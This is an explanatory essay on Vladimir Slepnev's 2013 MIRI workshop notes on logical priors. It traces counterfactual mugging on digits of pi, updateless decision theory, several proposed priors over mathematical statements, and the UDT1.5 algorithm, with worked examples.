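# Vladimir Slepnev's notes on logical priors from the September 2013 MIRI workshop

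## The problem before the workshop: bets on mathematical facts, 2009 to 2012

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* is an essay in decision theory that Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 15 September 2013. Slepnev asks whether an agent that was once uncertain about a mathematical fact, and has since worked it out, should act on what it now knows or on the odds it gave before. He recounts three attempts to define a "logical prior", a fixed set of weights on mathematical possibilities that would let an agent keep acting on its earlier odds. Two attempts failed, and the third produced a decision algorithm that he named UDT1.5.

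Slepnev's notes came out of a workshop held in Berkeley, California, from 7 to 13 September 2013. It was the fourth Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of its past meetings, names eleven participants, including Slepnev, then at Google; Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, who shares the credit for most of the ideas in the notes; Wei Dai, an independent researcher whose earlier proposals the notes built on; and Ilya Shpitser, a specialist in causal inference then at the University of Southampton. The workshop covered open problems about how an ideal agent should make decisions, including one that was already four years old.

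### Doubt about what is already settled

Yuan (2016) begins *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. The digit is mathematically determined, but nobody knows it, and someone forced to bet would probably give each of the ten digits about a one in ten chance. This is logical uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, it can be resolved with enough calculation, without observing the world.

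Ordinary probability theory has no place for this kind of doubt, because the answer can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. They cover adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. Calculating a digit of pi is a mechanical procedure on whole numbers, so one can write the calculation out as a proof in PA. If the millionth digit is odd, PA proves it, though the proof may be very long.

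If a reasoner is certain of the axioms, then the conjunction of the finitely many axioms used in the proof also has probability 1. When A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so "the millionth digit is odd" also has probability 1 and "the millionth digit is even" has probability 0, however long the proof is. A reasoner who obeys the rules of probability therefore already believes every theorem, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience. One who considers the digit equally likely to be odd or even has broken those rules.

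A theory is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless for most purposes, since ordinary logic lets one derive any statement from a contradiction. But inconsistency can be hard to spot. Suppose the millionth digit is odd, and someone adds to PA the axiom that it is even. The new theory is inconsistent, but the obvious way to show this is to calculate the digit, and a person who has not done so may work with the theory for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

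The other notion is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so they can write Con(PA) in the language of PA as a statement about numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). On the usual assumption that PA proves only truths about numbers, it cannot prove the negation either. Adding either Con(PA) or its negation to PA therefore gives a consistent theory. In contrast, PA can prove what any given digit of pi is, with enough work.

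### A coin toss replaced by a digit

The decision problem began as a puzzle about an ordinary coin. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, devised counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If you lose the toss, Omega asks you for $100. If you win, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Once you have lost, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays.

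In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Such a digit is a logical coin, a mathematical fact that does the work of a toss because nobody involved has yet computed it. With the millionth digit the rules are these: if it is even, Omega asks you for $100; if it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000 provided that you would have paid had it been even. At even odds, being a payer is worth

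½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and being a refuser is worth nothing.

With a metal coin, it is fairly clear what "would have paid" means because the coin could have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different. Nesov's answer was to treat the agent as a program whose code calculates the digit and tests whether it is odd. Suppose the digit is odd, so that Omega has to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. Omega replaces the test with the result for an even digit, then runs the altered program to see whether it pays. The altered program differs from the original, but it is a valid program and contains no contradiction.

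A commenter asked how Omega could work out what you would do if 0 were odd, supposing the bet were about the number 0 instead of the 10,000th digit of pi. Nesov's surgery needs a definite place in the code where the fact enters, and elementary arithmetic enters everywhere. The commenter also argued that even for a digit of pi there is no objective answer, only whatever Omega's own code computes. An agent that knew Omega's code could rewrite itself to get the answer that pays, and on such a loosely defined class of problems, every decision algorithm would have reason to modify itself. The problem goes away if Omega asks what you would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can then run your program on that message, but it comes back when you can check the digit yourself.

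### Updateless decision theory

Paying after a lost toss is the distinctive recommendation of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In most theories of rational choice, an agent revises its probabilities based on what it sees, then picks the best act according to the revised probabilities. After a lost toss, that means keeping the $100. A UDT agent instead picks the best policy according to its prior, the probabilities it started with, and follows that policy in whatever situation it is in. In the mugging, "pay if asked" has an expected value of $4,950 and "refuse if asked" has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays.

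In Wei Dai's first version of UDT, the agent received an input and looked for the best output for that input alone. In UDT1.1, a refinement, the agent chooses a whole map from possible inputs to outputs, then looks up its own input. Suppose two copies of an agent are labelled 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If each copy reasons only about its own label, it may have no reason to prefer either button, and the two may well press the same one. If both first choose the map "1 presses left, 2 presses right", they win.

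Both versions assume an agent with ample computing power that already knows the relevant mathematics and learns only from observations. Neither specifies whether an agent that has to calculate a digit of pi should set the result aside like an observation or use it as part of the arithmetic it reasons with.

### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai pursued that question in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, posted on 21 March 2012. In his example, you are an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and you check the calculation. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given you control of a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it had been even, Omega would have given an agent that wants only staples control of a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples maximizer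 now asks you for control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to a deal in which each side hands its universe to the other, because a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips is better than a 50% chance of 10^10.

Before you know the digit, the deal multiplies the expected number of paperclips by ten billion. Once you know it, keeping the deal means giving up every paperclip there will ever be. If you accept the argument, it is unclear where to stop. Wei Dai asked what deal you would have made had you not known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1+1=2. If you reject the argument, you have to ask whether you should have turned the deal down even before you knew the digit. Wei Dai's practical case was two people building an AI together who have to agree on its goals. They can fix the weight of each person's wishes now, without knowing many relevant logical facts,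 or leave the AI to work out a fair division later, when it knows more.

One commenter in the thread proposes a stopping point. An AI's programmers know the first digit of pi but not the millionth, so the AI should keep bargains over the millionth and ignore bargains over the first. On this view, the agent should keep bargains over facts that its builders did not know when they built it. The same idea appears in the 2013 notes as a prior that the agent inherits from its creators.

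### The argument from the successor

A week later, on 28 March 2012, Slepnev turned the puzzle back into counterfactual mugging in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. Abram Demski, who later worked on the same problem at MIRI, wrote in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) that this post already contains the essential idea of UDT1.5. UDT's selling point is that an agent should never need to bind itself in advance, because it will do later whatever it would have bound itself to do. Slepnev modelled binding oneself as writing a successor:

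1. An AI has to write a program P that will face counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI cannot calculate the digit. P will have all the computing power it needs. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI.
2. The only thing about P that affects the result is whether it pays when asked, so writing P amounts to supplying one bit.
3. Supplying that bit amounts to taking or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
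4. An AI that gives the digit anything like even odds takes the bet. It therefore writes a P that pays.

P will then pay at a time when "the digit is even" is as obvious to it as 2+2=4. If P would rather refuse, it is not the agent its builder would have built. Slepnev concluded that any AI that can bet on digits of pi seems to have to keep an unchanging logical prior and continue caring about worlds it knows are impossible.

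The second step, which looks like the weak one, holds even if P calculates the digit first and lets its answer depend on the result. P gets the request only if the digit is even, so a rule for what to do when asked and the digit is odd would never apply, which leaves only one bit to choose. This point comes from the thread under Wei Dai's post, where an earlier version of the argument appeared.

The serious objection to paying came from a commenter under Slepnev's post, who pointed out that a UDT agent works with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees a lost toss, it learns only where it is in that collection. The world with the won toss keeps its old weight, so the $10,000 there still counts. When the agent finds out that the digit is even, it learns that the collection never had a world with an odd digit, so paying for the sake of that world gains nothing. The value of the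 policy "pay if asked" then depends on whether one calculates it before or after the request arrives. The commenter had no general rule for weighing the two valuations against each other, but thought that in this puzzle the agent should keep its money.

In the bargaining thread, one participant defended the same answer at greater length. They argued that agents on the two sides of a coin toss can coordinate only by ignoring the one bit that distinguishes them, and may use everything else they both know. Any agent with a calculator can find the millionth digit of pi, so the paperclip maximizer and its counterpart may both use it, and once they do, the staples maximizer has nothing to trade. Another participant replied with a version of the successor argument, asking on what grounds you would have refused if Omega had come before you could do the calculation and offered to replace you with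 an AI that would later hand over control. The defender noticed that learning the digit seems to make the game worth less *whichever way the digit turns out*, changed sides more than once, and finally said they were confused.

That challenge is hard to meet. Someone who thinks P should refuse must either tell the builder to turn down a bet worth $4,950 or accept that a sensible builder will write programs that act against what they know. The only other option is to deny that the bet and the mugging are the same problem. The bet pays whenever the digit is odd, but the mugging pays only if Omega, in a world where the digit is odd, concludes that P would have paid after verifying that it was even, which P could never have verified. The first commenter under Slepnev's post called the problem ill-defined for this reason, which brought back the difficulty of 2009. Someone replied that Omega could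 compare the lengths of proofs, and this suggestion became the starting point for the third attempt in the notes.

Some commenters suspected that probability was the wrong tool. One observed that no consistent assignment can make the axioms certain and leave the digit at 50%, and would not have been surprised if the right treatment of logical uncertainty turned out to be "not completely Bayesian". However, step 4 does not require full probability theory, only an agent that will risk $100 to win $10,000 on a digit it has not calculated. An agent that declined such bets would give up a great deal.

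Slepnev warns at the start of the post that it is "very speculative and probably confused", and he calls the demand for a permanent logical prior "a very tall order". He ends by asking whether the conclusion can be escaped and what a formal logical prior could look like.

By the time of the workshop, the second question had become more specific. In the 2013 notes, Slepnev looks for an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi but still calculates the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it. An agent that kept its probability for an odd digit fixed at one half would fail the second requirement. Offered a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, the agent would accept without calculating, for an expected gain of $4,950. If it calculated first and accepted only if the digit was odd, it could expect $5,000.

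## The first two attempts: random theories and scored theories

For an agent to pay in the mugging, its logical prior has to give some weight to the millionth digit being even when it is in fact odd. The rest of arithmetic also has to keep working alongside the false digit, or there is no way to say what Omega or the agent would do. By mid-2013 people around MIRI had built several probability distributions over mathematical statements, though mostly for other purposes.

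### Two priors from 2012

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), generated theories at random in first-order logic, the logic in which PA is usually written. The process draws random sentences from a simple grammar that produces short sentences more often than long ones. It discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept, and it never stops. A sentence's probability is the chance that it appears in the resulting theory. A sentence that logic alone can prove never contradicts the kept sentences, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, which gives it probability 1. A sentence that logic can refute gets probability 0.

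No computer can carry this out exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore gave an approximation. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, a program draws random sentences, searches for a contradiction for a time t after each draw, and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. The run ends when A or not-A comes up, and the next run uses a larger t. The share of runs that end with A approaches A's true probability, since a long enough search finds any contradiction.

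At any finite t, the program treats a statement whose proof is too long to find just like a statement that has no proof. People reason in a similar way. Demski's example is Marin Mersenne, who wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implies that 0 = 1, but the contradiction is hard to find. However, the program's uncertainty about provable statements exists only in the approximation and fades as t grows. The prior itself assigns probability 1 to every consequence of the axioms, like any distribution that obeys the laws of probability.

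Benja Fallenstein, another decision theorist in the same circle, made the limit on reasoning part of the definition. Earlier formal versions of UDT searched for a proof of what each option would yield and had no basis for choosing if they found none. Fallenstein wanted to use probabilities in those cases. The method starts with every way of labelling the sentences of PA below some enormous length as true or false. It then goes through PA's theorems up to an even larger number and drops each labelling that one of them refutes. The remaining labellings get equal weight, a choice Fallenstein made for lack of a better idea.

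A small example (not Fallenstein's) has only two sentences, "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", and so four labellings. An early theorem, that every whole number is even or odd but not both, leaves two labellings with a weight of ½ each. If the list of theorems is long enough to include the value of the digit, only one labelling is left.

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a 2014 LessWrong post, restates the idea more simply. You toss a fair coin for every statement, and if the result contains a contradiction of length D or less, you toss all the coins again. Each provable statement gets probability 1 once D is large enough. A statement longer than D keeps probability ½, because no contradiction that short can involve it.

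Neither Demski's prior nor Fallenstein's came with a guarantee that the probability of a true generalization would approach certainty as more examples were seen. Demski's prior lacks this property because "There is a counterexample" is consistent with any finite number of favourable cases, so the chance of drawing it never drops below a fixed minimum. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin of Princeton proved that having the guarantee has a drawback. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes the result, which covers computable distributions that satisfy some plausible coherence conditions. If such a distribution converges to certainty on every true statement of the form "every number n passes this test", where a computer can run the test, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass this test".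 ("For every number there is a larger prime" has this form.) Sawin's theorem limits what a prior over all of arithmetic can achieve, but it does not apply to digits of pi, since a finite calculation decides them.

### A coin toss for every open axiom

The participants at the September workshop started from a construction by Fallenstein and Christiano. As *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes it, you begin with a theory that has no axioms and give it weight 1. Then you go through all possible axioms in turn. If the current theory T already proves or disproves an axiom A, you do nothing. Otherwise you add either A or not-A to T, choosing at random.

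The notes give no worked example, so take two logically unrelated statements A and B, use a fair coin, and suppose that the list begins with "A or B", A, B, "A and B". This leads to four theories:

| "A or B" | A | B | "A and B" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, by toss | true, by toss | true, by toss | true, already settled | 1/8 |
| true, by toss | true, by toss | false, by toss | false, already settled | 1/8 |
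| true, by toss | false, by toss | true, already settled | false, already settled | 1/4 |
| false, by toss | false, already settled | false, already settled | false, already settled | 1/2 |

A has probability 1/4 and B has probability 3/8, which add up to 5/8. The probabilities of "A or B" (1/2) and "A and B" (1/8) also add up to 5/8, as the laws of probability require. But the numbers depend on the order of the list. If A and B had come first, each of the four combinations of their truth values would have had weight 1/4.

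Slepnev writes that the construction gives a nonzero probability to every consistent theory with finitely many axioms, and well-behaved conditional probabilities, such as the probability of Con(PA) given PA. He admits to glossing over the fact that PA's induction axiom is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property, which no finite number of axioms can replace. With fair tosses, the chance that infinitely many come out right is zero. Conditioning on PA therefore requires a modified construction, which Slepnev leaves to the reader as an exercise.

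The construction works for Con(PA) because PA leaves that statement open, so a coin toss can decide it. You don't toss a coin for a digit of pi once T contains the axioms needed to calculate it. Suppose again that the millionth digit is odd. If those axioms come first, T proves "the digit is odd", however long the proof, and you skip the toss. If "the digit is even" comes first, the toss may add it to T, but at least one axiom of arithmetic must then come out false. Ordinary arithmetic therefore fails in every theory where the digit is even, so an even digit has probability 0 given PA. An agent using this prior would refuse to pay.

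### Attempt 1: checking only for short contradictions

To fix this, the participants weakened the consistency check. They still added axioms one by one, but required only that the theory so far be locally consistent. A theory is locally consistent if it has no *short* proof of a contradiction, for some reasonable meaning of "short". PA plus "the digit is even" passes this test if the calculation is long enough, so it can have positive weight.

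However, the procedure can get stuck. This never happens with full consistency, because if T+A and T+not-A both lead to a contradiction, T proves both not-A and A, so T was already inconsistent. With local consistency, this argument fails. Suppose you look for contradictions of up to 10 lines, and T+A and T+not-A each have a 9-line refutation. You can refute T itself by joining the two, first deriving not-A and then using it to reach a contradiction, but that takes about 18 lines, which is over the limit. T therefore passes the check, but T+A and T+not-A both fail it, so the procedure can't continue.

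Dead ends of this kind are unavoidable if "short" means a fixed number of lines, though the notes do not go this far. If the procedure never got stuck, it would end with a theory that contains A or not-A for every sentence A and has no contradiction of, say, 10 lines or fewer. If this theory contains P and "P implies Q", it cannot contain not-Q, since that would give a contradiction in a few lines, so it must contain Q. Each step of reasoning therefore stays inside the theory, and so does any chain of steps, however long. A long proof of a contradiction would put both a sentence and its negation in the theory, which is itself a short contradiction. Such a theory is therefore consistent, so any attempt to build an inconsistent theory, the kind the procedure was meant to include, must hit a dead end.

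The participants considered adjusting the probabilities retroactively. When a branch dies, its weight has to go to the surviving branches, which changes the probabilities of sentences dealt with long before. The probabilities change again as more branches die. Slepnev saw no way to guarantee that the probabilities would converge and thought they might oscillate, so the group dropped the idea.

Fallenstein's 2012 prior involves a similar adjustment, since the surviving labellings share the weight of those that drop out. A commenter under *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction* worked out how far a single contradiction can move it. Suppose X currently has probability ½, and take a sentence Y that has not figured in any contradiction so far. Y, "Y implies X" and not-X cannot all be true. Of the labellings that make X false, a quarter make both Y and "Y implies X" true, and these drop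 out. The weight of not-X falls from ½ to ⅜, and the probability of X becomes

½ ÷ (½ + ⅜) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Infinitely many sentences can serve as Y. Whenever the probability of X returns to ½, another of them can push it up by the same amount, so the commenter expected the probability never to settle. Someone replied that not-X has matching contradictions of about the same length, and that the two kinds might cancel out at every depth of search. Neither side had a proof. One participant doubted that convergence mattered, since an agent with a computable utility function may not need the limit.

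Another commenter in that thread proposed a rule meant to converge. It puts the sentences in order, decides each by coin toss, and searches for contradictions up to a length limit that grows over time. Whenever it finds one, it reverses the latest sentence involved and searches again. The commenter argued that the early sentences eventually stop changing. As stated, the rule can run into the dead end just described. If a sentence and its negation both lead to short contradictions, the rule reverses that sentence back and forth forever. Even a repaired version would settle only on consistent theories, as the commenter intended, so it would not provide lasting doubt about a digit of pi.

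### Attempt 2: a score for every theory

The second attempt dropped the step-by-step procedure and scored all complete theories, consistent or not. A complete theory is one that takes a side on every statement. The scoring uses a probability distribution over local consistency constraints, such as "if a theory contains P and 'P implies Q', it contains Q". A theory's *quality* is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random from this distribution. Consistent theories satisfy every constraint and have quality 1. An inconsistent theory breaks at least one and scores lower, but it still has a score, so the method can't get stuck.

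The quality of a single statement is that of the best theory containing it. In an invented example, the proof that the millionth digit is odd relies on three constraints, which a random draw picks with probabilities of 5%, 2% and 1%. A theory that contains both PA and "the digit is even" must violate at least one of them. If it can violate only the last and satisfy every other constraint, the two together have quality 0.99. This seems a reasonable way to express that an even digit is nearly, but not quite, consistent with arithmetic.

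Omega needs more than a score, though. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, it has to evaluate a logical counterfactual, a claim about what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. Slepnev and Christiano tried this definition:

A counterfactually implies B if quality(A and B) = quality(A).

The idea is that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B. If adding "the agent pays" to "the digit is even" does not lower the theory's quality, the agent would have paid.

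The definition fails even when A is true. PA has quality 1, and so do PA+Con(PA) and PA+not-Con(PA), because both are consistent. PA therefore counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that PA is *inconsistent*. The same thing happens with any consistent A and any B that A leaves undecided, because A+B and A+not-B are each part of some complete consistent theory and so have quality 1. For a consistent A, then, "A counterfactually implies B" means only that B is compatible with A. If A leaves open whether the agent pays, A counterfactually implies both that it pays and that it refuses.

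Slepnev rejected the definition because of the Con(PA) example. The definition has another weakness, which the notes do not discuss, when A is false, as it is in the mugging. The best theory with an even digit breaks whichever constraints carry the least weight. In the example above, the 1% constraint might concern the definition of pi or a step in the agent's own calculation. If it concerns the definition of pi, the agent's program may find an even digit and pay, but if it concerns the calculation, the program may find an odd digit and do something else. What the agent "would have done" then depends on how someone happened to weight the constraints.

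*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, a later proposal, avoids the double verdict by letting a counterfactual world assign probabilities to statements. You start with a theory containing only A and draw random sentences, shorter ones more often. You keep a sentence if it is consistent with what you have kept so far and also with a background theory, such as PA. The probability of B given A is the chance that the theory you end up with implies B. That theory cannot imply both Con(PA) and its negation, so their probabilities add to 1. But because the theory is always consistent, it has the same difficulty as the coin-toss construction, where starting from "the digit is even" forces you to reject some axiom of arithmetic. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* introduces another prior, which Demski designed as an alternative to the one the workshop eventually settled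 on.

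## The third attempt: random proofs and the UDT1.5 algorithm

After two failed attempts, the participants still had no way to say what an agent would do if the digit were different. They began the third by asking what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not actually take, a simpler question that had already come up in earlier versions of UDT.

In those versions, the agent is a program A() that returns an action. Its world is a program U() that runs the agent and returns a utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is. The agent searches for proofs of statements such as "A()=1 implies U()=5" and takes the action with the highest proven utility. But A() returns only one action, so any such statement about another action has a false premise, which makes it true in ordinary logic whatever utility it gives. If A() returns 2, for example, PA can prove both "A()=1 implies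 U()=5" and "A()=1 implies U()=0".

### Natural and spurious proofs

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* separates such statements by how their proofs work. A natural proof derives the action's outcome without fully simulating the agent. A spurious proof simulates the agent, shows that it does not take the action, and uses this to derive any utility.

An agent that trusts a spurious proof can make the proof come true. Fallenstein first noticed this danger, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a concrete case. The world returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 otherwise. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The program searches only for a proof of X, the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most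 5".

Suppose X has a proof. The program finds it, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, and X is true. The second half of X holds because the agent takes no other action. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves a statement of this form, it also proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that it can't do better than 5, and passes up 10.

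A spurious proof usually has to go through the agent's whole run, so it is long. In the 2012 thread under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, someone turned this into the rule that if two counterfactuals share a false premise, the one with the shorter proof is truer. Omega can apply this rule to the digit. Suppose the digit is odd. If "the digit is even implies that the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even implies that the agent refuses", Omega concludes that the agent would have paid. This gives Omega a definite calculation, which answered the complaint that the logical mugging is not well defined.

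Another commenter asked what happens if the digit has a very short proof. The agent might then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it pays, and penalizing it for that seemed unfair. The reply was that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as simple as 1≠1, the agent would have known the result in advance and had no reason to commit to paying.

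But natural proofs are not always shorter than spurious ones. In the example with 5 and 10, adding a long calculation to the branch of the world program that returns 10 lengthens the natural proof that 10 is available. The spurious proof does not use that branch, so it stays about the same length.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant later proposed a version of the proof-length rule as an informal conjecture, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which it fails. The agent takes action 1 if its own search for a certain proof succeeds. PA has a short proof that action 1 would yield a utility of 0, which is intuitively wrong. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and concludes that the search must have succeeded, an inference from effect to cause. In one variant, PA also proves the opposite, but only through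 long proofs that simulate the agent and show that it does not take action 1. The rule therefore picks the wrong counterfactual. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes that the rule works for a narrower class of agents and worlds, those definable in a logic of provability, though its author was not very confident that this revised claim was true.

### From proof lengths to probabilities

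The workshop participants used the rule in a softer form, turning lengths into probabilities. Giving each counterfactual a probability based only on the length of its proof does not work, because in a complicated problem every relevant proof may be long. For counterfactuals that exclude each other, however, one can compare the lengths. If their proofs have lengths L1, L2 and so on, and P(L) is the weight for length L, the first gets probability

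P(L1) ÷ (P(L1) + P(L2) + ...).

For example, measure length in bits and let P(L) be 2^−L. If the natural proof takes 1,000 bits and the only spurious one takes 1,010, the natural counterfactual gets 1024/1025, or about 99.9%.

The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, so the participants looked for a random process that would make it an actual case of Bayes' theorem. You generate random proofs in PA, with a probability that depends on length, and throw out the invalid ones. You then treat each proved statement "X implies Y" as an arrow from X to Y. This gives a probability distribution over all provable arrows, including those that start from false statements. The conditional probability

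P(U()=u | A()=a)

is the probability that a random arrow ends at "U()=u", given that it starts at "A()=a" and ends at some statement of the form "U()=...".

For any action, these probabilities add up to 1. The action the agent takes leads to the real utility with probability 1, since PA proves no false statements about what the two programs return. For an action the agent does not take, PA proves implications to many different utilities, and the natural utility gets most of the probability if its proof is much shorter than the others.

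Utilities also need an upper limit, which the notes do not mention. Spurious proofs exist for every number, and some enormous numbers can be written briefly, so even a very improbable arrow to a utility of 10^(10^10) could outweigh everything else in the average.

This also works for an inconsistent theory, which still has short and long proofs and so has a distribution over arrows. Slepnev and Christiano could therefore take a list of theories, some of them inconsistent, give each a weight, and add up their weighted distributions. For the digit, the list might be PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", with a weight of ½ each. The procedure never gets stuck because it never checks for contradictions. The weights stay fixed however much the agent calculates. Sampling more proofs gives it a more precise estimate of probabilities already fixed by the prior, and finitely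 many samples are enough for any desired precision.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent with these weights pays in the mugging, but it still takes ordinary bets on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev found the fix in UDT2, an idea that Wei Dai sent to a private mailing list on 25 January 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

Wei Dai was trying to solve a different problem, in which two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One agent has 10^100 computation steps and the other has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its own options, the agent that takes longer to decide is likely to simulate the other, prove what it will do, and then defect. Wei Dai thought each agent should instead turn itself into a program that simulates the two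 original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into that same program within a time limit.

UDT2 generalizes this. The agent chooses among programs it could become and takes into account how long it spends choosing. One of the options is to keep thinking and decide later. Wei Dai never made the proposal fully precise, and when he reposted it, he wrote that he was not very happy with it. Slepnev kept the choice among programs but left out the time spent choosing. He called the result UDT1.5 to avoid using up a major version number on something that might be wrong.

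The complete algorithm needs a world program U() and a weighted list of theories T1, T2, ..., which may be incomplete or inconsistent. It works as follows:

1. For each program B that the agent A could run, consider the statements "if A runs B, then U()=u" for different values of u.
2. Pick a theory at random according to the weights, and then a random valid proof in that theory. The probability of u given B is the chance that the proof establishes "if A runs B, then U()=u", given that it establishes "if A runs B, then U()=something".
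3. Look for a program B that approximately maximizes the expected value of U() under these probabilities.
4. Run B and return its result.

If the agent has observations, it passes them to B as input, so choosing B also fixes a map from inputs to outputs, as in UDT1.1. Slepnev thought that, with PA as the only theory, the algorithm gave the same answers as earlier versions of UDT.

Under UDT1.5, every agent is in the same position as the builder in the 2012 argument, who has to write a program before knowing the digit. The program may calculate the digit, but the agent chooses the program using only the prior.

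### The mugging and the straight bet

Slepnev reports that the algorithm handles both kinds of offer, but he does not work through the numbers. Suppose the even and odd theories have equal weight, calculation is free, and the direct proofs in the two theories are equally long and much shorter than any others. The mugging has its usual stakes, and the straight bet wins $100 if the digit is even and loses $90 if it is odd.

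| Offer | Program | Result in the even theory | Result in the odd theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Calculate, then refuse if the digit is even | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Accept without calculating | $100 | −$90 | $5 |
| Straight bet | Calculate, then accept only if the digit is even | $100 | $0 | $50 |

The agent pays in the mugging and calculates in the bet, as Slepnev wanted.

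The last row depends on what a calculation yields in a theory with a false axiom. Suppose the digit is odd. The even theory has a short proof that the calculating program wins $100: the program finds the correct parity, which is even by assumption, so it accepts and wins. The theory also has a long proof that the program declines, which works through the calculation step by step. The short proof has nearly all the weight, so the program gets credit for $100 in the even theory. When the agent runs the program, the program finds an odd digit and declines, so the agent loses nothing.

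The mugging also needs a rule for how Omega decides what the agent would have done. Slepnev gave one in a reply to a commenter called Jonii (listed on LessWrong under *All of Jonii's Comments + Replies*). If the digit is odd, Omega looks for a short proof, in PA plus "the digit is even", that the agent takes some action. If that proof is much shorter than PA's proof that the digit is odd, Omega concludes that the agent would have taken that action. Two different actions can't both pass this test, because their short proofs would combine into a short proof that the digit is odd. Slepnev called this an approximate definition that fails in edge cases.

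### Calculators in impossible worlds

A commenter under the notes proposed a program that seems to beat paying every time. It calculates the digit and pays only if the result contradicts Omega's claim that the digit is even. If the digit is even, the calculation agrees with Omega and you keep your $100. If the digit is odd, Omega considers what you would have done had it been even. Your calculation still gives an odd digit there, so you know the request isn't real and pay, and Omega gives you $10,000. At even odds this strategy is worth $5,000, $50 more than always paying. Someone had suggested much the same strategy in 2009, when the logical version of the puzzle first came up.

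The strategy works only if the imagined calculator shows the real digit. A follow-up comment considered a calculator that is counterfactual too and shows an even digit. The calculator then agrees with Omega in both cases, so the program never pays and its value drops to zero. Slepnev had assumed this version. He told Jonii, who also thought that clever agents could see through the request, that in a counterfactual even a powerful calculator "will give you the wrong answer". The program is therefore worth nothing under UDT1.5, where the even theory has a short proof that a working calculator shows an even digit.

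Jonii objected that the part of an agent's mind that checks the digit is also a calculator, and saw no reason why Omega should change some calculators and leave others alone. Nesov answered that nobody changes any calculator. One reasons about the same situation from different assumptions, and so reaches different conclusions about what the calculators show. Jonii still thought the right behaviour would remain largely arbitrary until someone specified what it means to test a logical counterfactual. Shpitser, the specialist in causal inference at the workshop, was not sure there was "a clean story yet" and was not convinced that logical counterfactuals were the right approach. Another participant shared the doubt but thought it more productive and more fun to explore what an idea implies before worrying about whether it is right.

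The arrows give Jonii a partial answer, which is that a false axiom affects the statements that short proofs connect it to. Suppose the axiom defines pi by one formula and the agent's calculator uses another. If there is a short proof that the formulas agree, the calculator shows an even digit in the even theory. If every such proof is longer than the calculation, the theory may not clearly determine what the calculator shows.

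Other commenters questioned the coin. One raised the 2009 objection again, this time about a world where 1=0. The reply was that a disproof of "the billionth digit of pi is even" may be very long, and a proof of what the agent would do much shorter. Someone else asked how Omega had picked the digit and why anyone should think the choice was fair. The person who replied said that the agent's initial uncertainty about mathematics determines whether the coin is fair, but admitted that this was a big assumption.

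### How much depends on proof length

The worked cases assumed convenient proof lengths. Changing the lengths shows how fragile the results are, a check that the notes do not make.

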